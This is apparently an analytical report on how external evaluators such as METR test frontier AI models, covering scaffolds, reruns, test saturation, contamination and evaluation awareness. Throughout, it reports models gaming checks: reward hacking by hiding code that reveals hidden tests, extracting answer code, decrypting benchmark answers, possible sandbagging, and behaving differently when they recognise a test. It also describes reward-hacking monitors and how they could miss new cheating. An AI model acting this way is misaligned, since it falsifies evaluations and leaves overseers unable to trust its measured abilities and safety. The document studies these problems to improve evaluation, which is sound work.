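METR estimated that Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's default scaffold, but less than an hour with Codex, even though OpenAI makes both Codex and the model. The comparison is rough because METR could not run the two scaffolds on exactly the same tasks. Still, time horizons had recently been doubling about every four months, so an evaluator who used only Codex would have made the model look about six months less advanced than it was.

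Evaluators can bring several scaffolds to a review, but they can't tell beforehand which will suit the model. Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on *CORE-Bench Hard* with its developer's coding agent than with the test's own scaffold. But METR suspects that OpenAI designed its coding agent, Codex, for a different kind of work from the tasks in METR's suite.

Comparing scaffolds properly takes many runs. If a team gives each of two scaffolds 20 practice runs, and each succeeds about half the time, the standard error of the difference between their success rates is

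√(0.25/20 + 0.25/20) ≈ 0.16,

or 16 percentage points. A scaffold that is really 10 points better would come out behind about a quarter of the time.

The token limit is easier to choose. Staff can set it high, then work out the score under any lower limit by counting runs that had not finished within that limit as failures. Codex-Max gained only modestly from tokens beyond five million per attempt. Staff could not have known this before they ran the model, and too low a limit would have understated its ability.

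METR also asked OpenAI whether it knew of better methods. OpenAI replied that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to drastically improve the model's performance. METR did not verify the reply and treated it as an assumption.

### Running and repairing the tests

METR runs each task six times because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. METR reports that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With a single run, the results on the mixed third would have depended on luck.

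Staff often have to restart runs because the software breaks or a task needs fixing. For Codex-Max, METR's staff read many failed runs from an earlier checkpoint and identified seven problematic tasks. The faults included ambiguous instructions and reliance on tools the model did not have. Leaving out the seven tasks raised Codex-Max's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, or about 28%. GPT-5's rose by the same proportion, so the faults had already affected the GPT-5 review, and METR could in principle have fixed them before reviewing Codex-Max.

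METR kept the lower figure as its main result. Its staff had looked for faults only in failed runs, so they would have missed any fault that let the model succeed when it should have failed. Removing only the unfairly hard tasks would bias the result upwards.

### Checking for reward hacking

METR used a monitor based on GPT-5 to look for reward hacking by Codex-Max. The monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and human reviewers confirmed 14. Those 14 were only about 4% of the runs, but marking them as failures cut the time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes.

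METR's monitor caught 95% of the known reward hacks by other models in old transcripts. It might do worse on a model that cheats in a new way, so people should also read some of the runs the monitor did not flag.

Cheating caused much more trouble in June 2026, when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

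| Treatment of Sol's cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not published |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

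Evaluators can choose a rule in advance for cases where the model cheats, but they won't know what the model could have done without cheating. To find out, they would have to close the loophole or forbid it more clearly, then run the task on the same model again. METR thinks that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, so this may take several attempts. For Sol, METR relied partly on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

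### Delays that a rehearsal could remove

A full rehearsal on the developer's current model would show whether the software can handle all 1,000 runs. It would also expose many faulty tasks, give reviewers practice and test the analysis code. Staff could then make repairs without using up days of access to the new model. A smaller rehearsal would be less useful, since some faults appear only when hundreds of runs use the same machines at once.

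Evaluators can't learn from a rehearsal how the new model's interface will differ from the old one's, which scaffold will suit the model or how it will cheat. People also have to read the model's transcripts, which don't exist until it runs. Two reviewers who each spent half an hour on every flagged run of Codex-Max would need 27 hours in total, and reviewing a model that cheated more often would take longer.

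Some delays depend on the developer. METR sent OpenAI its questions about Codex-Max on 5 November 2025 and received the most critical answers five days later. OpenAI could have answered many of the questions before METR had access to the model, because they were about how OpenAI had trained it and was using it internally.

METR has also saved time by running fewer tests. For Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to find an upper limit on the model's ability quickly. Mythos 5 succeeded on some tasks that no public model had solved, and METR could not establish a limit. It judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said that a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic.

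For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It also ran a few of its own tests during ten business days of access. Using the developer's information lets evaluators examine more than they could by testing alone, but their conclusions then depend more on what the developer tells them.

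### Limits set by access

However well a team has rehearsed, its connection to the model limits how fast it can work. If 1,000 runs use five million tokens each and the developer allows two million tokens a minute, the runs take at least 42 hours. If three organisations share the connection equally, as some testers told Axios they had to, each needs more than five days. If each run used 32 million tokens, the limit for Codex-Max, the 1,000 runs would take 11 days even without sharing.

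Even if evaluators wait for the public version, limits on its use may prevent them from getting statistically significant results, as Charnock and colleagues point out.

Developers may also hide a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Evaluators use that reasoning to distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that refuses or deliberately does badly (sandbagging). According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped show that sandbagging was unlikely and found many cases of cheating. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that greater access and better methods had made the GPT-5 evaluation more meaningful than earlier ones.

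OpenAI let METR see Codex-Max's reasoning only through a connection over which OpenAI might store data. This probably explains why METR examined the reasoning in just 81 transcripts, none of them from HCAST, its largest set of tasks. Software flagged seven transcripts as possible sandbagging, and human reviewers judged them all to be false alarms. METR drew no confident conclusion because the sample was so small.

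Unless evaluators get a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, they have to spend part of the review rewording them. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which apparently had fewer safeguards, along with the final checkpoint and access to its raw reasoning.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that reading a model's raw reasoning is no longer enough to detect deception. In an experiment with OpenAI, Apollo removed passages of o3's reasoning in which the model considered whether it was being tested. The rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Evaluators can't edit a model's reasoning like this through an ordinary connection. Apollo also wants access to fine-tuning and to activations, the numbers a model computes internally. It proposes that external evaluators generally get the same kinds of access as the developer's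 own testers.

Apollo has an interest in the proposal because it would receive this access itself, but the o3 experiment shows that evaluators with ordinary access can miss something important. The main objection is security. Charnock and colleagues warn that someone could use a leak from an evaluator to get around a model's safeguards or work out details of its design. They think technical and legal protections can probably reduce these risks enough. Evaluators can practise with activations and fine-tuning on models whose weights are public, but the practice helps in a review only if the developer grants the same access.

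### Starting with an earlier version

Evaluators can start sooner if the developer gives them an early checkpoint. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which would be sufficiently similar to the model due for release but available earlier. It left open how to define similarity and how to confirm the results.

METR's review of Codex-Max shows both the benefit and the risk.

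| Date in November 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 | METR gets access to an early checkpoint |
| 5 | METR gets a connection that shows the checkpoint's reasoning, and sends OpenAI its questions |
| 7 | METR gets access to another checkpoint |
| 10 | OpenAI answers the most critical questions |
| 11 | OpenAI tells METR to treat the checkpoint of 7 November as final |
| 12 | OpenAI warns that a bug may have affected the results and that METR should ideally repeat its tests |
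| 14 | METR sends OpenAI a preliminary report |

Unless METR states otherwise, its published results date from after the warning on 12 November. Its staff may have added some of them after sending the preliminary report. They still seem to have repeated much of the evaluation in about two days, not far from the one day the runs should take in theory. They had already spent eight days with the two checkpoints, so they had a working connection and knew how the model behaved. The early access helped them prepare for the repeat runs, even though they could not use most of the scores from it.

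METR used some results from the early checkpoint. METR had two software projects that would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours and that a person had to mark. The final version attempted each project twice and the early checkpoint three times, and all ten attempts failed. Combining the attempts gave METR more evidence, but only if the two versions were about equally able.

METR took 22 days to reach preliminary results on GPT-5 and 10 days for Codex-Max. Practice can explain only part of the difference, because METR also did less for Codex-Max. It treated the model as a possible small step beyond GPT-5 and did not assess whether it might sabotage work inside an AI company, which it had assessed for GPT-5.

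Developers can have much longer to change a model after the test. METR (2026) published its findings on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, but they dated from 23 September and concerned a snapshot that METR calls "Model 3 Early" in another report. Anthropic therefore had nearly seven weeks to change the model.

To show that two versions are similar enough, evaluators first need the developer to tell them what changed, including any further training, the material used for it, and changes to the safeguards or tools. Further training on code, for example, would be a reason to repeat the hacking tests, even if nothing else had changed.

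Evaluators should then run some of the same tests on both versions. Finding no significant difference proves little, because a small sample can easily miss a real difference. It is better to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then use an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out a difference of that size.

Suppose a team decides that a difference of 10 percentage points would matter. It runs 40 tasks six times on each version, and the differences between the versions on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 0.25. The standard error of the average difference is

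0.25 / √40 ≈ 0.04,

or 4 percentage points. At the usual 5% error rate, the team can call the versions equivalent only if the average difference it observes is below about 3.5 points. Two versions with exactly the same ability would pass about 60% of the time.

More runs per task help a lot here, because the results of two equally able versions differ only through chance variation between runs. With twelve runs per task, two such versions would pass about 95% of the time, but that takes 480 runs of the final version, almost half as many as METR's full procedure. Early access therefore saves less time on runs than on elicitation, repairs and practice in reading transcripts.

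A model's tendencies can also change while its average scores stay the same. Late safety training might make it refuse more often, or cheat in ways that are harder to notice. Evaluators need to compare these tendencies separately, and ruling out rare behaviour takes many runs. If the final version never does something in 300 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

Signs of danger carry over between versions more easily than reassuring results. If an early checkpoint can carry out a dangerous task, the developer already has a model with that ability, whatever it later releases. But a checkpoint that fails the task may gain the missing skill through further training. If evaluators have only a day or two to test the final version, they should therefore start with the dangerous tasks that the early checkpoint came closest to completing.

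## How soon prepared tests become too easy

If evaluators prepare a test months ahead, the new model may complete nearly all of it. A test is saturated when models score so high on it that it no longer measures their ability. Its useful life is the period in which it still gives informative results on new models. That period starts when the test is finished, even if no new model is available yet.

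### Why precision falls before scores reach 100%

Evaluators learn most from a question when the model has an even chance of answering it correctly. In the simplest version of item response theory, the statistics that exam designers use to estimate ability from answers, the information in a question is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. That product is 0.25 when p is 50%, but less than 0.05 when p is 95%. If a model gets 95% of a set of equally hard questions right, evaluators therefore need about five times as many questions to measure its ability as precisely as they could if it got 50% right. At 99%, they need 25 times as many.

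A test can also reach its ceiling well below 100% if its answer key contains errors, as that of *Humanity's Last Exam* does.

METR's tasks vary in length, so mainly the longest ones distinguish the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of 12 hours, but METR put its 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, at a little over an hour. Its success rate therefore fell slowly as tasks got longer. If the success rates of two stronger models with 50% horizons of 32 and 64 hours fall at the same rate, the first would complete about 60% of 16-hour tasks and the second about 70%.

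METR could not have detected that difference with the suite it released in January 2026. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which cites The Decoder. If each model either always succeeds or always fails at a given task, the standard error of its score on five tasks is about

√(0.24/5) ≈ 0.22,

or 22 percentage points. The weaker model would often score higher. METR would need about 100 tasks of that length to bring the standard error down to 5 points.

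Repeating the same five tasks would help much less, because a model's attempts at one task tend to have the same outcome. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that a model's attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. This would have happened in about 60% of cases if the attempts had been independent, with a success rate that depended only on the model and the task's length.

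### How METR's suite reached its limit

METR was already extending its tasks in autumn 2025 (*Progress Report September-November 2025*, 2025), but the revised suite of January 2026 was nearly saturated by the end of February.

Some tasks went from hard to easy from one model release to the next. METR listed the six public tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had not always succeeded. Four came from RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research problems. With Opus 4.6, the success rates on these four rose from 0% to 100%, 25% to 100%, 25% to 86% and 50% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks.

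RE-Bench became too easy partly because METR counts any result that matches the human average as a success, so a model that barely matches it gets the same mark as one that does far better. Evaluators can get more use out of such tasks by comparing the raw results, although METR needs to label each result a success or a failure to calculate a time horizon.

In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model stronger than Opus 4.6. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. According to Metavert, METR described this as "the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks". On 2 April, the journalist Timothy Lee suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. METR added the model to its chart on 8 May, with a warning that measurements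 above 16 hours were unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reported METR's results on the successor suite, which adds harder tasks. It found that the best public models had a time horizon of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the added tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others are more open-ended.

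For more than six months, METR therefore had no published suite that could reliably measure the strongest models. In that time it reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

### A rule for planning task length

An evaluator can estimate how long the tasks in a new suite need to be. Suppose the best models have a time horizon of H hours today, and the horizon doubles every D months. Building the suite takes B months, and the evaluator wants to use it for another S months. The best horizon will be H × 2^(B/D) when the suite is finished. By the end of its planned life, the suite will have to measure a horizon of

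L = H × 2^((B+S)/D).

For a test that takes six months to build and is used for six more, L is about 272 hours, or nearly seven 40-hour weeks. This assumes that horizons start at METR's 27 hours and double every 3.6 months. At METR's older estimate of seven months per doubling, L is about 89 hours.

| Building time | Useful life | Length needed, doubling every 3.6 months | Length needed, doubling every 7 months |
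|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 153 hours | 66 hours |
| 6 months | 6 months | 272 hours | 89 hours |
| 6 months | 12 months | 864 hours | 160 hours |
| 12 months | 12 months | 2,743 hours | 291 hours |

A month of delay in building a suite raises the required task length as much as a month of extra use does. This is the main drawback of preparing too early. If a suite goes unused for 3.6 months before the developer gives access to the model, its tasks need to be twice as long to be equally useful at the end of its use.

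L is the longest horizon the suite can measure reliably, and the suite needs some tasks longer than L. METR's old suite had tasks of up to about 30 hours, but its measurements became unreliable above 16 hours. At the same ratio, a suite that measures reliably up to 272 hours would need some tasks of around 500 hours.

The rule fits METR's experience fairly well. Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of 12 hours, appeared in early February. At 3.6 months per doubling, the best horizon should have reached 16 hours about a month and a half later, in late March, and METR tested Mythos Preview that month. The close match is partly luck, because METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 without the public tasks was about seven hours, and starting from that estimate would have moved the date to mid-June.

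### When timing people takes too long

Longer tasks take longer to build, which the calculation so far leaves out. Someone has to spend 272 hours on a 272-hour task before evaluators know how long it takes, and hiring more people doesn't shorten that time.

Suppose the rest of the building takes six months, and each task then needs a month of full-time work for every 160 hours of its length. B becomes 6 + L/160. With six months of use and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the rule becomes

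L = 27 × 2^((12 + L/160)/3.6).

The shortest task length that satisfies this is about 490 hours, nearly twice the earlier answer, and timing people on such tasks takes three months. If the other work of building the test took seven months instead of six, no task length would work, because longer tasks would take so much longer to time that models would always catch up with them before the end of the six months.

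Timing people on tasks also costs more as the tasks get longer. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. At METR's published base pay of $50 to $100 an hour, that time would cost $160,000 to $320,000, but the $1 million figure is plausible once evaluators pay bonuses, replace failed attempts and hire scarcer specialists. Two attempts at each of 50 272-hour tasks would take 27,200 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work for one person.

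Evaluators can avoid most of this by having experts estimate task lengths, as METR did for 26 of the 31 longest tasks in its January suite, but they then have to accept larger errors. ErnestScribbler found that if METR's human times were all wrong in the same direction, by about as much as individual people differ, models' horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. An error that affected every task equally would matter little for planning, since it would change H and L together. But if experts overestimated only the new long tasks by a factor of 2.3, the suite would become too easy about four months sooner than planned.

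A stricter measure can also keep a suite useful for longer. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon, and at 3.6 months per doubling, a tenfold increase takes about a year. Evaluators could therefore keep measuring the 80% horizon for about a year after the 50% horizon passes the suite's limit. METR notes that the two have followed very similar trends. However, the 80% horizon depends more on the method of analysis. Reasonable methods changed it by a factor of about two for Opus 4.6, compared with 1.5 for the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is also less relevant to some dangers, because a hacker who can run a model repeatedly may not mind if it fails half the time.

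### How far to trust the forecast

The largest source of error is the doubling time. *METR time horizons now 10x year* calculated from the January 2026 suite that horizons were growing tenfold each year, doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold growth each year before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, made up a large share of spending on computing. Kinniment and colleagues found the same 3.6-month doubling time in November, so the slowdown had not yet appeared in METR's trend.

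The 3.6-month doubling time comes from a fitted trend, and other readings of the data give different answers. The best horizon rose from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026. Those two points alone imply a doubling every 4.2 months. At that rate, the suite in the earlier example would need to reach about 196 hours instead of 272.

Progress could also speed up. Newsroom America mentions another METR study from November, which found that AI might be making AI progress at Anthropic twice as fast. The 3.6-month doubling time presumably already reflects some of that effect. If it halved to 1.8 months, a suite that took six months to build and had to stay useful for another six would need tasks as long as 2,743 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Evaluators should probably plan for a shorter doubling time than the latest estimate, because a suite that is too hard for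 a few months loses less of its value than one that is too easy.

A suite can be too hard, of course, so evaluators need tasks at many lengths, including some the current models can do.

The starting value of 27 hours may be too low because it comes from public models. External evaluators mostly want to test the next model, which may be well ahead. If that model's horizon is twice as long, the suite's tasks have to be twice as long too.

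The doubling time may also be wrong for dangers unrelated to software. The research group Epoch AI found in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in these fields, which makes it easier to train models in them with reinforcement learning. A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no similar acceleration, though Epoch AI had too little early data to be confident of that. A test of practical laboratory judgement might therefore stay difficult for longer than a coding test built in the same month, but nobody has published a doubling time for this skill to use in the formula.

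### Whether longer tasks are harder

The formula assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for models by about the same amount. The statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian tested this in October 2026 in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They used the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task was for AI, then compared those estimates with the time people needed.

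Task difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time humans took, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. A model could therefore move from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

That flat stretch would have misled anyone planning a suite for the models of the time. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 4 minutes, so with a doubling time of seven months, a suite that could measure horizons up to 30 minutes should have lasted about 20 months. But its 30-minute tasks would have been only slightly harder than its 4-minute ones, so a fairly small improvement in models could have saturated the whole suite.

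The assumption looks reasonable for tasks of half an hour to about 30 hours, where METR's data end. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks must follow the same pattern. If tasks of 30 to 272 hours turned out to be about equally hard for models, the suite could become useless almost as soon as models mastered the shortest ones. If difficulty rose faster with length than it does in METR's data, the suite would last longer than six months.

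Before the new model arrives, evaluators can run the new tasks on several existing models to look for a range where longer tasks are no harder. If those models complete 100-hour tasks as often as 30-hour ones, the extra length has made the tasks more expensive but not much harder. The check works only if the models succeed on some of the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into hours. After rescaling, their results almost exactly matched METR's published horizons, so evaluators could track ability this way if human time stops predicting difficulty.

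### The record of question sets

Question sets have no scale like hours of work, so evaluators can't use the formula on them. The nearest equivalent is the change in the odds of a correct answer. If a set's questions are equally hard, a given improvement in ability multiplies those odds by the same factor, whatever the starting score.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, shows how fast a score can rise from near zero. When Epoch AI announced it in November 2024, the leading models solved less than 2% of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25%. Epoch AI later measured only about 10% for the released version of o3, so part of the increase probably came from how much computing power OpenAI had used.

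A score of 25% is far from saturation. FrontierMath even became a more precise measure, because p(1 − p) rose from 0.02 to 0.19. But going from 2% to 25% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 16, and another improvement of that size would take the score to about 84%. Real sets mix easy and hard problems, so scores usually rise more slowly than this near the top. Even so, a score of 2% doesn't guarantee that a test will stay useful for several years.

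Scores on *Humanity's Last Exam* rose more slowly. The leading models scored below 10% when it came out in January 2025. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released eleven months later, scored 33% on the original questions. Errors in the answer key limit the achievable score to roughly 82% to 85%, so GPT-5.2 was still well below the maximum. Several stronger models have appeared since. The difficulty filter had removed questions that 2024 models could answer, which lowered the starting scores but didn't prevent later models from scoring higher.

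Models have come even closer to a perfect score on GPQA, which cost about $100,000 to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* recalls that this price shocked many academics. GPT-4 answered 39% of the questions correctly in 2023. By 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored about 93% on GPQA Diamond, the most strictly selected subset. When models miss so few questions, a few errors in the answer key can determine which of two models scores higher.

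### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

A saturated test can still show that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks a greater one. The interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, so METR could be fairly confident that the model had passed an eight-hour threshold but could not rule out that it had also passed a threshold of one 40-hour working week.

METR faced this problem again in June 2026, when even its hardest software tasks could not establish an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's ability. METR concluded that setting a limit by testing alone would require more hard tasks ready for use. It could not have built them during a review lasting days or weeks.

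METR still doubted that Mythos 5 could reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks, and on an open-ended research task the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. These failures are evidence of a limit, but it is harder to base a threshold on them than on a score, because someone has to judge how much each mistake would matter in a real project.

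For Mythos 5.1, METR used tests that take longer to become too easy. In one, called Sunlight, the model does open-ended research and writes a report. Another is a restricted version of NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where even a record time can be beaten. Evaluators can keep using such tests for longer than a list of tasks with a fixed pass mark. But they still have to decide what result would be dangerous, and a faster training run isn't a direct measure of risk.

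Showing that a model is dangerous is also hard, because test tasks are usually tidier than real ones. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easily checked tasks in METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America. A near-perfect score on hacking exercises therefore doesn't prove that a model could attack a well-defended company. But the developer can no longer use the exercises as a reason to believe that the model couldn't, and needs other evidence of safety, such as tests of its safeguards.

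Evaluators can state in their registered plan when a test will count as too easy. For example, a team might decide that if the model completes more than 80% of the longest tasks, the result cannot be used to claim that the model is below the danger threshold. Without such a rule, a developer under pressure to release the model could take the lack of an alarming result as reassurance, even though the test was too easy to produce one.

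Saturated tests also remain useful for checking the set-up. If a new model does badly on tasks that its predecessor always completed, the most likely causes are a broken connection, a poor scaffold or refusals.

### Whether AI can design the replacements

If models could design good evaluations, evaluators might be able to replace tests as quickly as they become too easy. Kinniment and colleagues included a test of this ability among METR's new tests. Models designed AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs.

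Newsroom America, summarising coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. But the same article quotes METR as saying that newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The article doesn't explain this apparent conflict. The statements may refer to different models, or METR's bar may be lower than what its staff would find useful in practice.

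METR describes fast progress from a low starting point. An expert still has to decide whether a borderline design measures anything dangerous, and rejecting ten plausible but flawed proposals may take longer than writing one good test. METR researcher Matt Putz expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on tasks like this, where success is hard to check. Evaluators therefore can't plan on models being good at designing tests by a given date.

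Models can help sooner with the parts of building that people can check easily, such as writing the code for an environment or looking for ways to cheat its scoring. If this cut the building time from six months to three, a suite meant to last six months would need tasks of up to 153 hours instead of 272, at the current doubling time. Timing one person on a 153-hour task would still take about a month.

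## Leaked questions, recognised tests and outdated assumptions

A test can be hard enough for a new model and still give misleading results. The model may have seen the questions in training, which evaluators call contamination. It may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would elsewhere. Or the test may rely on an outdated assumption, for example that people use the model only by exchanging text with it. Scores can look normal in all three cases, so each problem needs its own check.

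### Contamination

In direct leakage, the test's questions, answers or scoring rules get into the training data, so the score partly measures memory. A developer can also train on many tasks that resemble the test without using the test itself. The model then gains a real skill, but perhaps a narrow one, and its score overstates what it could do on work that looks different.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for direct leakage in four Chinese base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. The researchers showed each model several solved questions and one unsolved question from a test, then let it keep writing after it had answered. A base model normally continues with more questions in the same format. Some of these models wrote out other questions from the same test, word for word, with the official answers. The researchers counted a question as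 leaked only if all of it matched, including the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a coding test, including a spelling mistake in one problem, and 35% of GPQA's main set. DeepSeek's model reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of GPQA.

The researchers then rescored each model, marking every leaked question wrong. ERNIE's average across 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first of the four models to last. The other three lost between 1.3 and 5 points. The detected leaks could have added at most 16.6 points to ERNIE's average, because it might have solved some of those questions anyway. But the method misses any question that a model has memorised without writing it out.

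Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, studied older models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. This contamination raised scores on the original wording by about 19 percentage points relative to paraphrases of the same questions. Models trained only on legitimate practice material showed no such gain. Among 47 public models, contamination hardly changed the ranking, because it was small or affected the models about equally.

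That helps little when an evaluator uses a fixed danger threshold, since a shared ten-point gain brings every model ten points closer to it. With tests of dangerous capabilities, the error is usually on the cautious side, because a leaked hacking test makes a model look more dangerous than it is. But the developer may then dismiss a real warning as contamination. A leaked test of good behaviour is worse, because it makes the model look safer than it is.

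Leakage also occurs in agent tests. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, is to harmonise a tune in the style of Bach. The instructions give no vocal ranges, but when researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its list included all four ranges that the hidden scoring program checks. While solving tasks normally, it stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the older Kimi K3. These counts are weaker evidence than the copied HumanEval problems, because an AI judge made them and a model could guess some rules from general knowledge.

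To detect training on similar tasks, evaluators can change the tasks slightly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated an experiment that altered the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's success rate dropped by 13.3 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 15.8. Some of the drop could be because the altered tasks were harder. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) offers a check that needs no new tasks. It compares results across tests to see whether scores on one test rose suspiciously after that test was published.

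A model with web access can also find answers during the test itself. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, and decrypted the answers. Correcting for newly found cases lowered the score by only about a quarter of a point. Evaluators have to search the transcripts for such cases, because a check of the training data would not reveal them.

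### Training towards METR's suite

*How to game the METR plot* argues that developers could raise their models' time horizons without seeing any of METR's private tasks. In 2025 the best models had horizons between one and four hours, and METR's data included only 14 tasks of that length. The paper on HCAST, METR's main collection, describes the topic of every task. Most tasks in this range are hacking contests or machine learning problems, so a developer could buy or generate training tasks on the same topics. With so few tasks, one or two extra successes would raise the horizon noticeably.

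A few tasks can greatly affect a model's estimated time horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, yet METR estimated its time horizon at 59 minutes because it failed all the tasks that take two to four hours. There were only about six of those, mostly hacking contests.

The author doesn't accuse any developer of doing this on purpose. Developers have commercial reasons to train on programming and machine learning, which is why the author thinks the trend may not hold for other kinds of work. A METR employee replied that other ways of fitting the curve also show exponential growth. That answers the author's doubts about the statistics, but not the complaint about the choice of tasks. One of the researchers behind the original METR paper disagreed with parts of the post but listed the limited number and range of tasks among the main reasons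 people misread time horizons.

Keeping the tasks private prevents a model from memorising solutions, but a one-line description of a task is enough to train a model on the same topic. If METR kept the descriptions secret too, readers would have no way to judge what a "four-hour task" involves.

Private tasks may not stay private after their first use, either. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that evaluators usually reach an unreleased model through the developer's servers, where the developer could record every question. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, had this in mind when they tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set and held back the fully private one. METR's rule that a host must not store its data reduces the risk, but METR has to trust the host to follow it. Bucknall and colleagues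 suggest using cryptography and special hardware to rely less on trust.

### Evaluation awareness

Recognising a test does no harm unless the model then behaves differently. Unfortunately, evaluators can measure recognition much more easily than its effect.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could distinguish test transcripts from real use, using 746 transcripts of both kinds. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest.

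The researchers asked the models directly, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of what models notice unprompted. They also depend on the models having answered honestly. The judgements depended partly on which model had written the transcript. In a separate comparison, six models judged one another's real-use transcripts, and all six found Claude Opus 4.5's the most like real use. Li and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a model's test transcripts with real ones from the same model family.

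A simpler method is to count how often a model mentions, without being prompted, that it might be in a test. The count is a lower limit on how often the model recognises a test, since it can do so without mentioning it. AISI used both methods in its three days with Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports the results.

| Model | Mentions being tested, unprompted | Recognises a single test when asked | Picks the test out of a pair when asked |
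|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 15% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3% | 45.5% | 80% |

Opus 4.6 was the best of the three at recognising tests, but an evaluator who only counted mentions would have concluded that it was the least aware.

Researchers with access to a model's internal activations can look for signs that it recognises a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal difference between test prompts and real ones in all six models it examined. Anthropic found very high rates of unspoken awareness of being tested when it put Opus 4.6 in a contrived scenario where the model could blackmail someone.

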